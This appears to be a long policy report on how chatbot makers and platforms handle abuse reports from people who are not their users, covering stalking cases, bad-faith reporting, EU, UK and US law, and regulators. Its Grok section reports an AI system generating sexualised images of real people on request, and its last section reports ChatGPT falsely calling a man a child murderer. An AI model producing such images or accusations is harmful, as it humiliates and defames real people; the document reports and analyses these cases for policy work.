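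The wording of the PDF can fill that gap. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an American investigation in which an undercover agent chatted with the administrator of several child abuse sites. The man told the agent what he had typed into ChatGPT and how it had answered. The government then obtained a warrant for whichever account held those exchanges, and OpenAI apparently complied. Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was highly unlikely because the warrant specified one prompt and two long responses.

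The woman has a long response but no prompt, and her ex-partner may have edited the text. A whole paragraph about her would still be close to unique, but thousands of people writing thrillers may have asked for the line "I know where you live." Pfefferkorn gives a similar warning about search engines: the people who look up a street address may include party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist. Pfefferkorn also asks how far back OpenAI can search for a phrase, and how much work that takes.

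A careful reviewer would therefore first search only the account linked to the email address for sentences from the PDF. If that failed, software could search all accounts for several long passages and show the reviewer only the matches. The reviewer would then have to check whether ChatGPT produced the passage in the matching account or the user pasted it in. The search would also find the woman's own account if she had pasted the PDF into ChatGPT to ask whether a machine wrote it.

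A shared link avoids nearly all of this work, but it doesn't show who typed the prompts or whether a threat is sincere. Any user can have a chatbot write a threat in somebody else's name and then share the page.

### What marks in a file can prove

Most files carry metadata, hidden notes such as the author's name, the software used and the time of creation. The creation time could help a reviewer find the right chat within an account. But anyone can edit these notes with free software, and a screenshot of a document does not include them.

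Provenance marks, which record that a particular company's tools made a file, are harder to fake. OpenAI puts two in its images: C2PA metadata, a signed record of the file's origin, and SynthID, a watermark hidden in the picture. The metadata can hold more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI added watermarks to audio in July 2026 and began extending its marks to text in the EU in October.

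Anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to an OpenAI web page that looks for these marks. The woman could use it to check her ex-partner's boast that he used ChatGPT. OpenAI says a positive result indicates that its tools generated or exported the file, so a letter that her ex-partner wrote himself and had ChatGPT turn into a PDF might also carry a mark.

The checker shows only whether it found a mark, so it doesn't identify the account. A malicious reporter could also generate a cruel image herself, get a positive result and claim that her ex-boyfriend had sent it. A negative result proves very little because people can strip metadata, and watermarks can degrade as content moves around online, as OpenAI acknowledges. Text pasted into a new document may never have carried a mark.

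### Reports made in bad faith

A stalker can report his victim. *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025), a statement from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, warns that survivors may be asking chatbots personal questions about their safety. For example, a woman might have asked how to leave home unnoticed or whether she can legally carry pepper spray. A reviewer who has read a report from her husband might think she is planning an attack. She would lose her chats if the company banned her, and a detailed reply to her husband would reveal that she is planning to leave.

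Some people may report a user for their own gain. For example, an illustrator might want a competitor to lose a paid account in the week of a deadline.

The most dangerous scheme uses the police against the target. When Al-Sibai published her article, OpenAI had not told her how it would stop people from typing threats in somebody else's name. An attacker could open an account in the target's name, type a threat, and then report it while posing as a frightened ex-girlfriend. The reporting channel would let him add a second piece of false evidence, which would agree with the chat because he had written both.

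A company can check the account's history for signs of this trick. An account opened yesterday and used only for threats is suspicious, especially if the report arrived an hour later. This doesn't prove fraud, because a banned stalker may also open a new account. If the company calls the police about such an account, it should tell them that it hasn't confirmed who uses the account.

Chatbot companies do not appear to publish figures for malicious reports. The best numbers come from YouTube's system for removing videos that infringe copyright. Between July and December 2023, YouTube's reviewers judged 6.17% of the removal requests sent through its public web form to be abusive, meaning somebody had probably lied about owning the material. The figure for 2025 was also above 6%. A further 6.48% of those 2023 requests were invalid, often because the sender had left out necessary information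 or picked the wrong form.

False copyright claims are only a rough guide to false stalking reports, because the motives differ. A false copyright claim can bring in money or silence a critic, while a false stalking report usually comes from a personal grudge. YouTube also counts only the abuse that its reviewers caught. But anyone handling harassment reports would recognize the kinds of abuser it lists: impersonators, competitors, and "reputation managers" who use copyright claims to remove videos they consider defamatory. Some of these reputation managers may really have been defamed and have chosen copyright claims because those claims get videos removed.

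Someone whose video YouTube has removed can file a counter notification. If YouTube accepts it, the claimant receives a copy and has ten business days to show that a court case has begun, or the video goes back up. This is a sensible way to settle a dispute between two businesses, but it would be a terrible one for a woman and her stalker. A counter notification must include the sender's address, so if he had her video removed, she could contest it only by giving that address to him.

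### An invented month of reports

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot company receives 10,000 reports in a month, of which 200 describe a real danger. Its reviewers uphold 90% of the reports of real danger and wrongly uphold only 5% of the others. A second reviewer then checks the account's history for every upheld report, and confirms 90% of the correctly upheld reports and 10% of the wrongly upheld ones.

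| Stage | Real danger | No real danger | Share that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Upheld by the first reviewer | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Upheld after the check of account history | 162 | 49 | 77% |

Nearly three-quarters of the findings from the first review are wrong because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, as they do in a search of all users. The second check removes most of these errors, but it also raises the number of real cases the company misses from 20 to 38 out of 200.

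The second check also works this well only if it uses different evidence from the first. If the second reviewer rereads the same chat, a novelist's murder scene may mislead both reviewers. If the second check passed half of the false findings, 245 would remain and only 40% of the upheld reports would be correct. OpenAI says its reviewers consider surrounding conversations and patterns of behaviour over time. This is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI does not say that a second person considers it.

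After the first review, the company should take steps it can undo, because some of the 180 real victims may be harmed before the second check is done. It could save a copy of the relevant chats, switch off sharing, and stop the chatbot from writing about the named person in that account. Innocent users would hardly notice these steps. The company should not ban people on the first finding alone, because that would wrongly ban 490 users a month, almost three for every dangerous one.

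A temporary suspension is hard to undo fully. Jane Doe's lawyers argue, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that restoring her stalker's account after a day validated his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong. A suspension also gives a violent man reason to suspect that somebody reported him. Quiet restrictions are therefore safer for both parties until the second check is finished, unless the chatbot is helping the user hurt someone.

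Before banning a user permanently, the company should wait for the second check and, if there is time, for the user's answer. He may have an innocent explanation, as Doe's stalker probably did for the chat title about fetal suffocation. The company can tell him which rule it believes he broke and how to appeal without telling him that anyone complained. He may still guess that someone did, so the company should warn the person who reported him before it contacts him. Even with these precautions, the company would wrongly ban up to 49 people a month, so someone who had no part in the original decision should review appeals.

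### What may the company tell the reporter?

OpenAI cited privacy when it told Doe that it could not discuss action against a user, but American law seems to allow a company to say more. The most relevant statute is the Stored Communications Act. Its section on voluntary disclosure (reproduced by FindLaw) forbids a provider to reveal the contents of a user's communications to anyone unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent. The emergency exception covers only disclosure to a government body. If the Act applies to chatbots, a company can therefore send a threatening chat to the police in an emergency, but generally not to the person threatened.

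The Act lets a provider give any private person a record about a customer, as long as the record does not include the contents of communications. Telling a victim that the account has been closed reveals nothing the user wrote, so this part of the Act doesn't seem to prevent it.

The law is unsettled on whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that prompts and responses are protected contents, since courts have treated search queries and web form entries that way. But OpenAI failed to persuade Judge Corley of this in the Tumbler Ridge suits. She also noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the chats, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The shooter is dead, and a living user who objected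 might have a stronger case.

OpenAI has taken a more relaxed view of confidentiality when defending itself. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in a separate privacy suit, the company argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying her prompts might be disclosed to third parties. If those terms allow OpenAI to disclose a user's prompts, it is difficult to see why it cannot tell a victim the outcome of her own report in one sentence.

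European data protection law is stricter, because the fact that a company closed someone's account is personal data about him. The company would need a lawful ground for telling the person who reported him, and protecting her from violence is a plausible one.

The risk that someone will misuse the company's reply is a better reason for caution than the law. A stalker could submit his ex-wife's email address and use the reply to find out whether she has an account. The company can limit this risk by disclosing an outcome only when it upholds the report after the second check, when it has good grounds to believe the reporter. Every other reporter would get the same reply, whether the company found no account or an account with no violation.

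After upholding a report, a company could send a reply as short as this: "We upheld your report, number 4417, and have restricted the account. We will tell the user on Thursday, without naming you. We will keep the relevant records until 1 June, and police can request them by quoting this number. If you are in danger, call the police now." The reply doesn't quote the user's chats, but it tells the person who made the report when to be careful and how to protect their evidence.

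An unsuccessful reporter needs a reply too. It should say that a person has read the report and that the company has taken no action, and explain how to ask for another review. It should also list the evidence that would help most, such as other email addresses and longer passages of text. If every unsuccessful reporter gets the same list, the list doesn't reveal whether an account exists.

The alerts that Doe sought in her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* would have gone further by telling her whenever the man tried to use ChatGPT. That would have amounted to continuing surveillance of one person on behalf of another, and a court should decide whether to allow it, rather than support staff.

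### Keeping the chats for a court

Evidence can disappear while a company is deciding what to do. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) will preserve a user's data for up to 90 days when a government agency makes a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. OpenAI warns that it may not keep the records without such a request. The policy excludes requests from private litigants, so a victim who needs the chats should immediately ask the police to send a preservation request.

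A 90-day preservation period would have ended before Doe sued. If the police had asked OpenAI to preserve the man's chats on the day of her notice, 13 November 2025, the period would have ended on 11 February 2026, and she sued on 9 April. A second request would have extended it to 12 May.

In May 2025, the judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, which happened to preserve evidence for victims. The order covered temporary chats, which the company had previously kept for 30 days, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The duty ended on 26 September, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). Doe wrote to the company about seven weeks later.

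Few victims' advocates would want that order reinstated. NNEDV objected to it because survivors may believe the chats they delete are private, and Tech Policy Press published a similar warning. It would be much safer to copy only the chats relevant to an upheld report, store the copy where nobody using the account can see it, and delete it after a fixed period. In the invented month, copying the chats of all 670 users the first reviewer flagged would preserve the evidence for 180 of the 200 real cases.

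A victim can also hire a lawyer. American courts generally expect a company that can foresee a lawsuit to keep the relevant evidence, so a letter announcing a claim may do more to preserve the chats than a web form. To obtain the chats for a suit against the stalker himself, she needs a subpoena or court order that a California court has issued or adopted. OpenAI does not accept these through customer support. It may object if she has not first tried to get the chats from him, and it notifies him before disclosing them where it legally can. She should therefore have the chats preserved before she asks for them, or he may delete them when he hears about the request.

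Even a victim who is already suing the developer may have to fight to get the logs preserved. OpenAI rejected Doe's request to preserve the full logs for trial, according to The Decoder.

### Who could help with the checking?

Domestic violence and stalking organisations could send reports on a victim's behalf. A caseworker can confirm who the victim is, listen to the voicemails and recognise a pattern that a content reviewer would miss. If half of 200 reports from these organisations described real danger, instead of one in 50, the same first reviewer would uphold 90 correctly and 5 wrongly, so about 95% of the findings would be right before any second check.

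YouTube's figures give some support to vetting the people who file reports. Its reviewers found abuse in 6.17% of requests made through the open form, but in 0.96% and 0.00% of those made through two tools restricted to selected users. Vetting probably explains only part of the gap, because people with access to these tools are also likely to have clearer claims and more practice.

Companies must keep the open form because intermediaries have limits. Abusers sometimes pose as victims to charities too, many organisations have no staff to spare, and a man whose neighbour is harassing him may not know that a stalking service would help him. Companies could also offer organisations they have vetted a faster route and more detail about outcomes than they would risk giving a stranger. These organisations would need independent funding, because they may hesitate to criticise a company that pays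 them.

The faster route should lead to an urgent queue, with reviewers who can open the account, save the chats, restrict the user and pass the case to whoever handles police referrals. This need not be expensive: if a tenth of the hypothetical 10,000 reports went to this queue and each took an hour, the company would need about seven full-time reviewers, plus cover for nights and weekends. It could select these cases by asking specific questions on the form, such as whether the user knows where the reporter lives and whether the user has set a date. A box marked "urgent" would be less useful, since almost everyone would tick it.

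Giving more people access to accounts puts users' privacy at greater risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports two users' allegation that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without consent. A reviewer could also be a stalker. The company should record every account a reviewer opens and let reviewers open only accounts in their assigned cases.

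Independent review of refusals would help victims whom the company has wrongly turned away. In the invented month, the company refuses 9,789 reports, and only 38 of them describe real danger, so nobody could sensibly re-examine them all. But 18 of those 38 are among the 459 reports that the first reviewer upheld and the second rejected. An outside reviewer who read only those 459 would read fewer than 5% of the refusals and see nearly half of the missed cases. The other 20 victims would have to ask for a review themselves, which they can do only if the company tells them it refused their reports.

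## What do online platforms owe people who are not their users?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires social networks in the European Union to tell people when their reports are refused and to let them contest the refusal, even if they have no account. Suppose the ex-partner posts his fake psychological assessment on a social network that the woman has never joined. She can do far more about the post than about the emailed PDF, because the post has a web address that she can send to the company and check later.

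### From a notice to an outside ruling

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets "any individual or entity" notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The person reporting it has to explain why they think the content is illegal, say exactly where it is, give their name and email address, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. The company must acknowledge the notice, decide on it in a "timely" and objective way, and tell the person the decision and how to challenge it. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days.

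If the network leaves the post up, Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, so the network can't leave it to software alone. Her ex-partner has the same right if the network takes his post down.

Under Article 21, either of them can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. She would pay little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case, and the company doesn't have to follow its decision. If the network took two weeks over her notice and a month over her complaint, she could wait more than four months for the outside body's decision. That wait might be tolerable if the post were a cruel essay, but a decision that late would be useless if the post gave her new address.

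A trusted flagger could send the notice for her. Under Article 22, a national regulator gives this status to organisations that have expertise in illegal content and are independent of the platforms. Platforms must handle trusted flaggers' notices first, but an organisation that sends too many poor notices can lose the status. Under Article 23, platforms must also warn anyone who often sends manifestly unfounded notices, and then stop processing that sender's notices for a time.

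These duties depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information that its users provide. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public at the user's request. A search engine looks through websites and returns results.

| Duty | Hosting service | Online platform | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and answer notices from anyone (Article 16) | Yes | Yes | Only for content it hosts |
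| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety (Article 18) | Yes | Yes | Only for content it hosts |
| Run an internal complaints system (Article 20) | No | Yes | No |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | Yes | No |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers (Article 22) | No | Yes | No |
| Assess risks to society every year (Article 34) | No | If very large | If very large |

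Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 to 22, which probably lets off a start-up with seven employees like the companion app Nomi.

A badly designed form can make the right to send a notice almost worthless. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had put unnecessary hurdles in front of people reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Reaching the right tool took between 11 and 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has promised to cut this to two, let people choose a common category of illegal content instead of writing a legal explanation, and drop messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made these promises binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under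 the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

The Commission might also object to the legal explanation that OpenAI's form asks for, although Meta's promises bind only Meta.

Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that an easier form doesn't change what happens after somebody submits it. Meta will also add a text box and allow three files in its appeals process, but these are for people contesting its moderation decisions, such as the removal of their own posts. It is unclear whether a woman whose notice Meta has refused will get them too. People who have been reported are also unhappy. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told Ströbele Romero that her group had documented more than 700 cases in Europe in 2026, and that account holders described seeking redress under the Act as largely fruitless.

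Official figures are too inconsistent to show how well the system works. Platforms publish the actions they take on notices in their own reports and send them to a central EU database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the two and found that the numbers often differed by a factor of ten or more. Snapchat and LinkedIn had far more notice-based actions in the database than in their reports, while Pinterest and YouTube had far fewer.

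### Does any of this reach a private chat?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier as a very large online search engine. That status is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The additional duties that OpenAI must meet by January 2027 don't include Articles 20 to 22, which apply to online platforms rather than search engines. The designation therefore gives a stalking victim no new right to appeal against OpenAI's decision on her report.

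It may still help her indirectly. OpenAI will have to assess the risks that its service creates, and the Act lists gender-based violence among them. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. One step the Act suggests is handling notices faster and better, particularly those about "cyber violence". A regulator could ask OpenAI why its assessment overlooked people like Jane Doe, or why it had done nothing about a risk it had identified. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on these risks, as Slaughter and May explain.

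It is less clear whether the assessment must cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function doesn't always search the web, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. However, the Act also requires companies to assess "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. The designation also lets vetted researchers request data for studies of these risks. Researchers might use this to ask how many outsiders' reports OpenAI could trace to an account.

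Article 16 applies to hosting services of any size, so it doesn't depend on the designation. Shared links and public custom GPTs fit the article well because they resemble posts. Private chats are harder to classify. OpenAI stores them for the user, as a hosting service would, but the Act covers information "provided by" the user, and ChatGPT writes the answers. A court could find that OpenAI hosts the instruction to make a woman sound unstable but not the report that ChatGPT wrote in response.

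The woman would also have to show where the content is and why it is illegal. The Act accepts other identifying details where an exact address isn't enough, so she might be able to use an email address and a few distinctive sentences. Illegality may be the bigger obstacle, because her ex-partner may have broken the law by sending the report to her colleagues, not by keeping it in his chat history. The Act's definition of illegal content helps her a little. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of language models as an aid to writing notices, quotes the definition as including information that the law makes illegal because it relates to illegal activities.

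The classification matters even more when someone's life is in danger. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. The crime need only be likely, whereas OpenAI's voluntary policy refers to an "imminent and credible" risk. If private chats count as hosted content, OpenAI already has a legal duty in Europe to report some threats to the police, and a victim's notice could alert it to such a threat.

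### Britain's "affected persons"

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires companies to let "users and affected persons" complain about content they consider illegal. An affected person is someone in the UK who doesn't use the service but is the subject of the content or belongs to a group the content targets. Parents of a child who uses the service or appears in the content also qualify, as do adults who help another adult use the service.

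The woman in the fake assessment is therefore an affected person even if she has never had an account. A wife who watches her husband become delusional usually isn't one, unless the content is about her or he needs her help to use the service. Her observations could be the company's earliest warning, but British law gives her no right to make the company accept them.

The complaints procedure must be easy to use and lead to appropriate action. An affected person can also complain that the company is breaking its safety duties or making reports too difficult. She can't take her own case to an outside body, as she could in the EU. Ministers can create a system for this by regulation, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, must advise them whether to. Ofcom accepts complaints itself but can't investigate individual ones, according to its *Online safety rules*.

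In October 2026, Ofcom received X's first quarterly report on how the platform handles suspected hate and terrorist content that users flag. X was reviewing this content faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal material, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

As Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act covers chatbots only when they work like one of the services it regulates. One main kind is the user-to-user service, where users can come across content that other users have created or shared. This includes a Grok picture posted on X, and would include a companion bot that one user builds and others talk to. The other main kind is the search service, which would include ChatGPT when it searches the web. A conversation that only one person sees, with no web search, seems to fall under neither. OpenAI's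 British policy accepts reports from third parties, but the woman with the emailed PDF might find it hard to argue that the Act entitles her to make a report.

### Forty-eight hours in the United States

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to act much faster than the European and British laws do, but it covers only intimate images. The person shown, or somebody acting for her, sends a signed request with enough information to find the image, a statement that she didn't consent, and her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any copies.

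The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the removal rules since 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). It also runs a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to submit them. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC suggests that platforms give every request a number and keep victims informed of its progress. It is unclear whether the agency has fined anyone yet.

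Breaches should be easy to prove. According to Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, one complaint is enough if it shows that someone made a valid request and that the image is still up. Neither the victim nor the agency has to know how the platform's reviewers work.

This speed makes wrongful removals more likely. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and it gives the person who posted it no right to object. A cautious company will therefore remove almost anything reported in the proper form, so a false claim can easily take down a journalist's photograph.

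The Take It Down Act applies to services that mainly provide a forum for content from users. The FTC counts messaging, image-sharing and gaming services among them, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. A faked nude that exists only in one man's chat history doesn't seem to be on a forum, so the Act probably doesn't help the woman it depicts until he posts it somewhere.

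The Act may also do little to stop people making such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity on three websites after the House of Representatives passed the Act in 2025 and MrDeepFakes, a large deepfake site, shut down. Activity on each site was no lower than the study estimated it would have been without these events. But the study was published before platforms had to remove anything, so it can't show whether the 48-hour rule works.

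The table below applies the report's six tests to the three laws, for a post on a social network.

| Test | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it open to non-users? | Yes, to anyone | Yes, to "affected persons" in the UK | Yes, to the person shown or a representative |
| Does it accept their evidence? | Reasons and a location | The Act doesn't specify | A signed request with enough detail to find the image |
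| Does it reach someone who can act? | Yes, the platform | Yes, the platform | Yes, the platform |
| Is it fast enough? | "Timely", with priority for trusted flaggers | The platform must remove illegal content "swiftly" | 48 hours |
| Does it explain and allow challenge? | Decision, complaint and outside body | Complaint, but no outside body yet | No appeal, but complaints to the FTC |
| Does it leave a record? | Company reports and an EU database | Ofcom must report on how companies handle complaints | The Act doesn't require one |

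### Testing a platform from outside

The best-known test of these reporting systems is now out of date. In an audit published in 2024, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours. After more than three weeks, it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

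The two sets of images were of the same kind, so the difference almost certainly came from the reporting form. American copyright law exposes a platform to damages if it ignores a valid claim, and in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images. The women in the pictures didn't exist, which may have made the nudity reports less convincing than a real victim's, but X's reviewers had no better reason to believe the copyright claims.

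Victims can't always make a copyright claim themselves. A woman usually owns the rights to a selfie, but not to a picture her ex-partner took.

Newer evidence is more limited. In May 2026, Indicator checked for working forms but didn't measure removals. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reports that Qiwei and colleagues have since studied how victims experience reporting and found the process often opaque, hostile and ineffective. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 audit since the 48-hour rule took effect. Repeating it would be a cheap way to find out whether X now responds to victims as promptly as it does to copyright owners.

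### Matching copies of an image

A victim who gets one post removed may find the same picture on another site the next day. Image-matching services such as StopNCII.org are meant to spare victims from reporting each copy. The victim creates a digital fingerprint of the picture on her own device. Participating companies then compare it with the pictures on their services and review any match.

The fingerprint has to stay nearly the same when the picture changes slightly, such as through cropping or a lower resolution. A common method called PDQ describes the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture with 256 ones and zeros. Two copies of one photograph might differ in 10 of those digits, while two unrelated photographs would differ in about 128. The software treats a small difference as a match. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the fingerprint in any useful detail.

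This works only if the victim has the picture and the service takes part. StopNCII is for adults, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for people under 18. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, found that victims seldom used the existing tools or didn't find them helpful, and that embarrassment and helplessness kept many from reporting. It suggests that face recognition might help victims find images they don't know about, though it would also be very useful to stalkers.

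Generative AI makes fingerprint matching less effective, because every new fake has a new fingerprint. If a man asks a chatbot for 20 nude pictures of a colleague, a fingerprint of the first probably won't match the other 19. Text is even harder to match, since a chatbot can reword a false accusation endlessly. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures can limit how far a fake spreads, but they don't stop a chatbot from making new ones.

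### Grok

The images Grok made of real people around the start of 2026 should have been unusually easy to report. Users of X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and the result appeared in the same public thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok combined into one step what used to take four, including finding a tool and posting the result. Both the picture and the request had web addresses. The same company ran the chatbot and the platform, so it could delete the picture, ban the user and change the model.

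The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had generated millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of them showed sexual abuse of children. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

The best-known account of reporting the images comes from a lawsuit that Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, filed against xAI in January 2026. She alleges that X first told her the images of her broke none of its rules, then promised that Grok would stop making them, and that Grok kept making them anyway. She also alleges that X retaliated by taking away her paid subscription and verification badge. xAI responded with its own suit in Texas, where it said its terms of service required her to sue. A woman without an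 account could hardly expect better treatment than St. Clair, who has a large following on X, and might not even see the images until a friend told her about them.

X first limited image creation through the public Grok account to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. In mid-January, X said it had also stopped that account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

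Fontana and colleagues collected their data after both changes, between 19 February and 27 March. They gathered about two million public conversations with Grok and examined the 50,041 that included a Grok-made image they could still retrieve. A language model picked out likely cases, and one of the researchers checked them by hand. In 1,526 conversations, or about 3%, a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced it. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person shown. The study has no comparable figure for early January, so it can't show how much the changes helped, but they didn't end the abuse.

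The study also suggests that banning users could achieve more than deleting images. Nine users made a fifth of the requests, and 170 repeat requesters made more than half. A platform will miss this pattern if it reviews each reported image without checking who requested it.

Many of these pictures may fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers nudity and sexual conduct. Only 42% of the conversations included a request to remove clothing or show more of the body. Others asked for a bikini, a sexualised costume or a suggestive pose. A schoolteacher whom Grok has put in a bunny suit may be as humiliated in front of her pupils as she would be by a nude picture, but she probably can't use the Act to have it removed within 48 hours. About 23% of the people shown were private individuals, but this figure is rough because the software often misjudged who was a public figure.

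Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom began its investigation on 12 January 2026. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet made any findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside the rules on reporting content harmful to children, but the rules on reporting illegal content appear to remain in the case. Ofcom could therefore still decide whether X gave the people in the pictures a proper way to complain. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

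The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). It concerns X's duty to assess and reduce risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images as low risk. The investigation was still open in early December. Lawsuits also allege that xAI left out standard safeguards and trained Grok on child abuse images. It is unclear how far the courts have got with these claims or with St. Clair's case.

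An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce the existing one against X. But unlike the reporting rules, the ban applies to the tools themselves, so it doesn't depend on a victim finding a picture.

### What a chatbot company could copy

Several of these practices would work just as well for private chats. A developer can give each report a number, let people describe the harm without naming a law, and review notices from experienced organisations first. It can also tell people its decision, give them six months to contest it, and have a human review the complaint. If OpenAI had followed these practices with Doe, she would have received a decision on her November 2025 report and could have challenged it while the man was still sending her threats.

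Removing a private chat helps its victim much less and may destroy her evidence. The 48-hour rule could still serve as a model if the deadline applied to a first human review and to reversible steps such as saving the chats.

Outside checks are the hardest part to transfer to private chats. Anyone with a link can see whether X has removed a picture, so Qiwei and colleagues could test the company without its help, and one complaint to the FTC can prove a breach. But a victim can't see whether OpenAI has restricted her stalker's account, so enforcing a deadline for private chats would require an auditor or a regulator with access to the company's records.

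Outside dispute settlement has a similar problem. Both sides can read a public post and argue about it, but in a dispute over a private chat, the outside body would have to read the man's conversations and rule on them without showing them to the woman who complained. She would have to trust a decision based on evidence she couldn't see, though at least someone outside the company would have read that evidence.

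## Which regulators take complaints from non-users?

Most regulators that accept complaints from non-users don't settle them. They treat complaints as evidence about a company and choose which ones to follow up. The main exceptions are Europe's data protection authorities and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which can order a company to do something for one named person. Someone whose report to OpenAI has brought no result may still turn to a regulator, because a regulator can make a chatbot company open its records without showing them to the complainant.

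### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's data protection complaint

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people whose personal data a company handles, whether or not they use its service. Under Article 77, they can complain to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the violation took place. The authority can fine the company and order it to correct or erase the data or to answer a request it has ignored. It must also tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their complaints. If they hear nothing for three months, they can take the authority to court under Article 78.

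The best-known complaint of this kind about a chatbot came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was sentenced to 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). The complaint, which the privacy campaign group noyb filed for him, describes him as a "regular person" who had never been accused of a crime (noyb, 2025).

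Holmen was technically a user, because he asked ChatGPT the question himself, but his rights under the GDPR did not depend on that. He worried that somebody else would read the story and believe it, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. People who never use ChatGPT have the same rights, but they would first have to learn from somebody else what it says about them.

noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results.

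When a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country of its main European office normally leads the case. OpenAI's main European office is in Ireland. noyb hoped Norway would keep the case, so it aimed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Irish office was not solely responsible, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. But by 30 June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb's case log has no later entries and still lists the complaint as pending more than 20 months after filing.

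ChatGPT stopped producing the false story without any order. noyb says this happened after an update, and links it to the fact that the chatbot now searches the web when someone asks about a person. Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information remains in the model. heise online reports that in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the error and could only block certain prompts.

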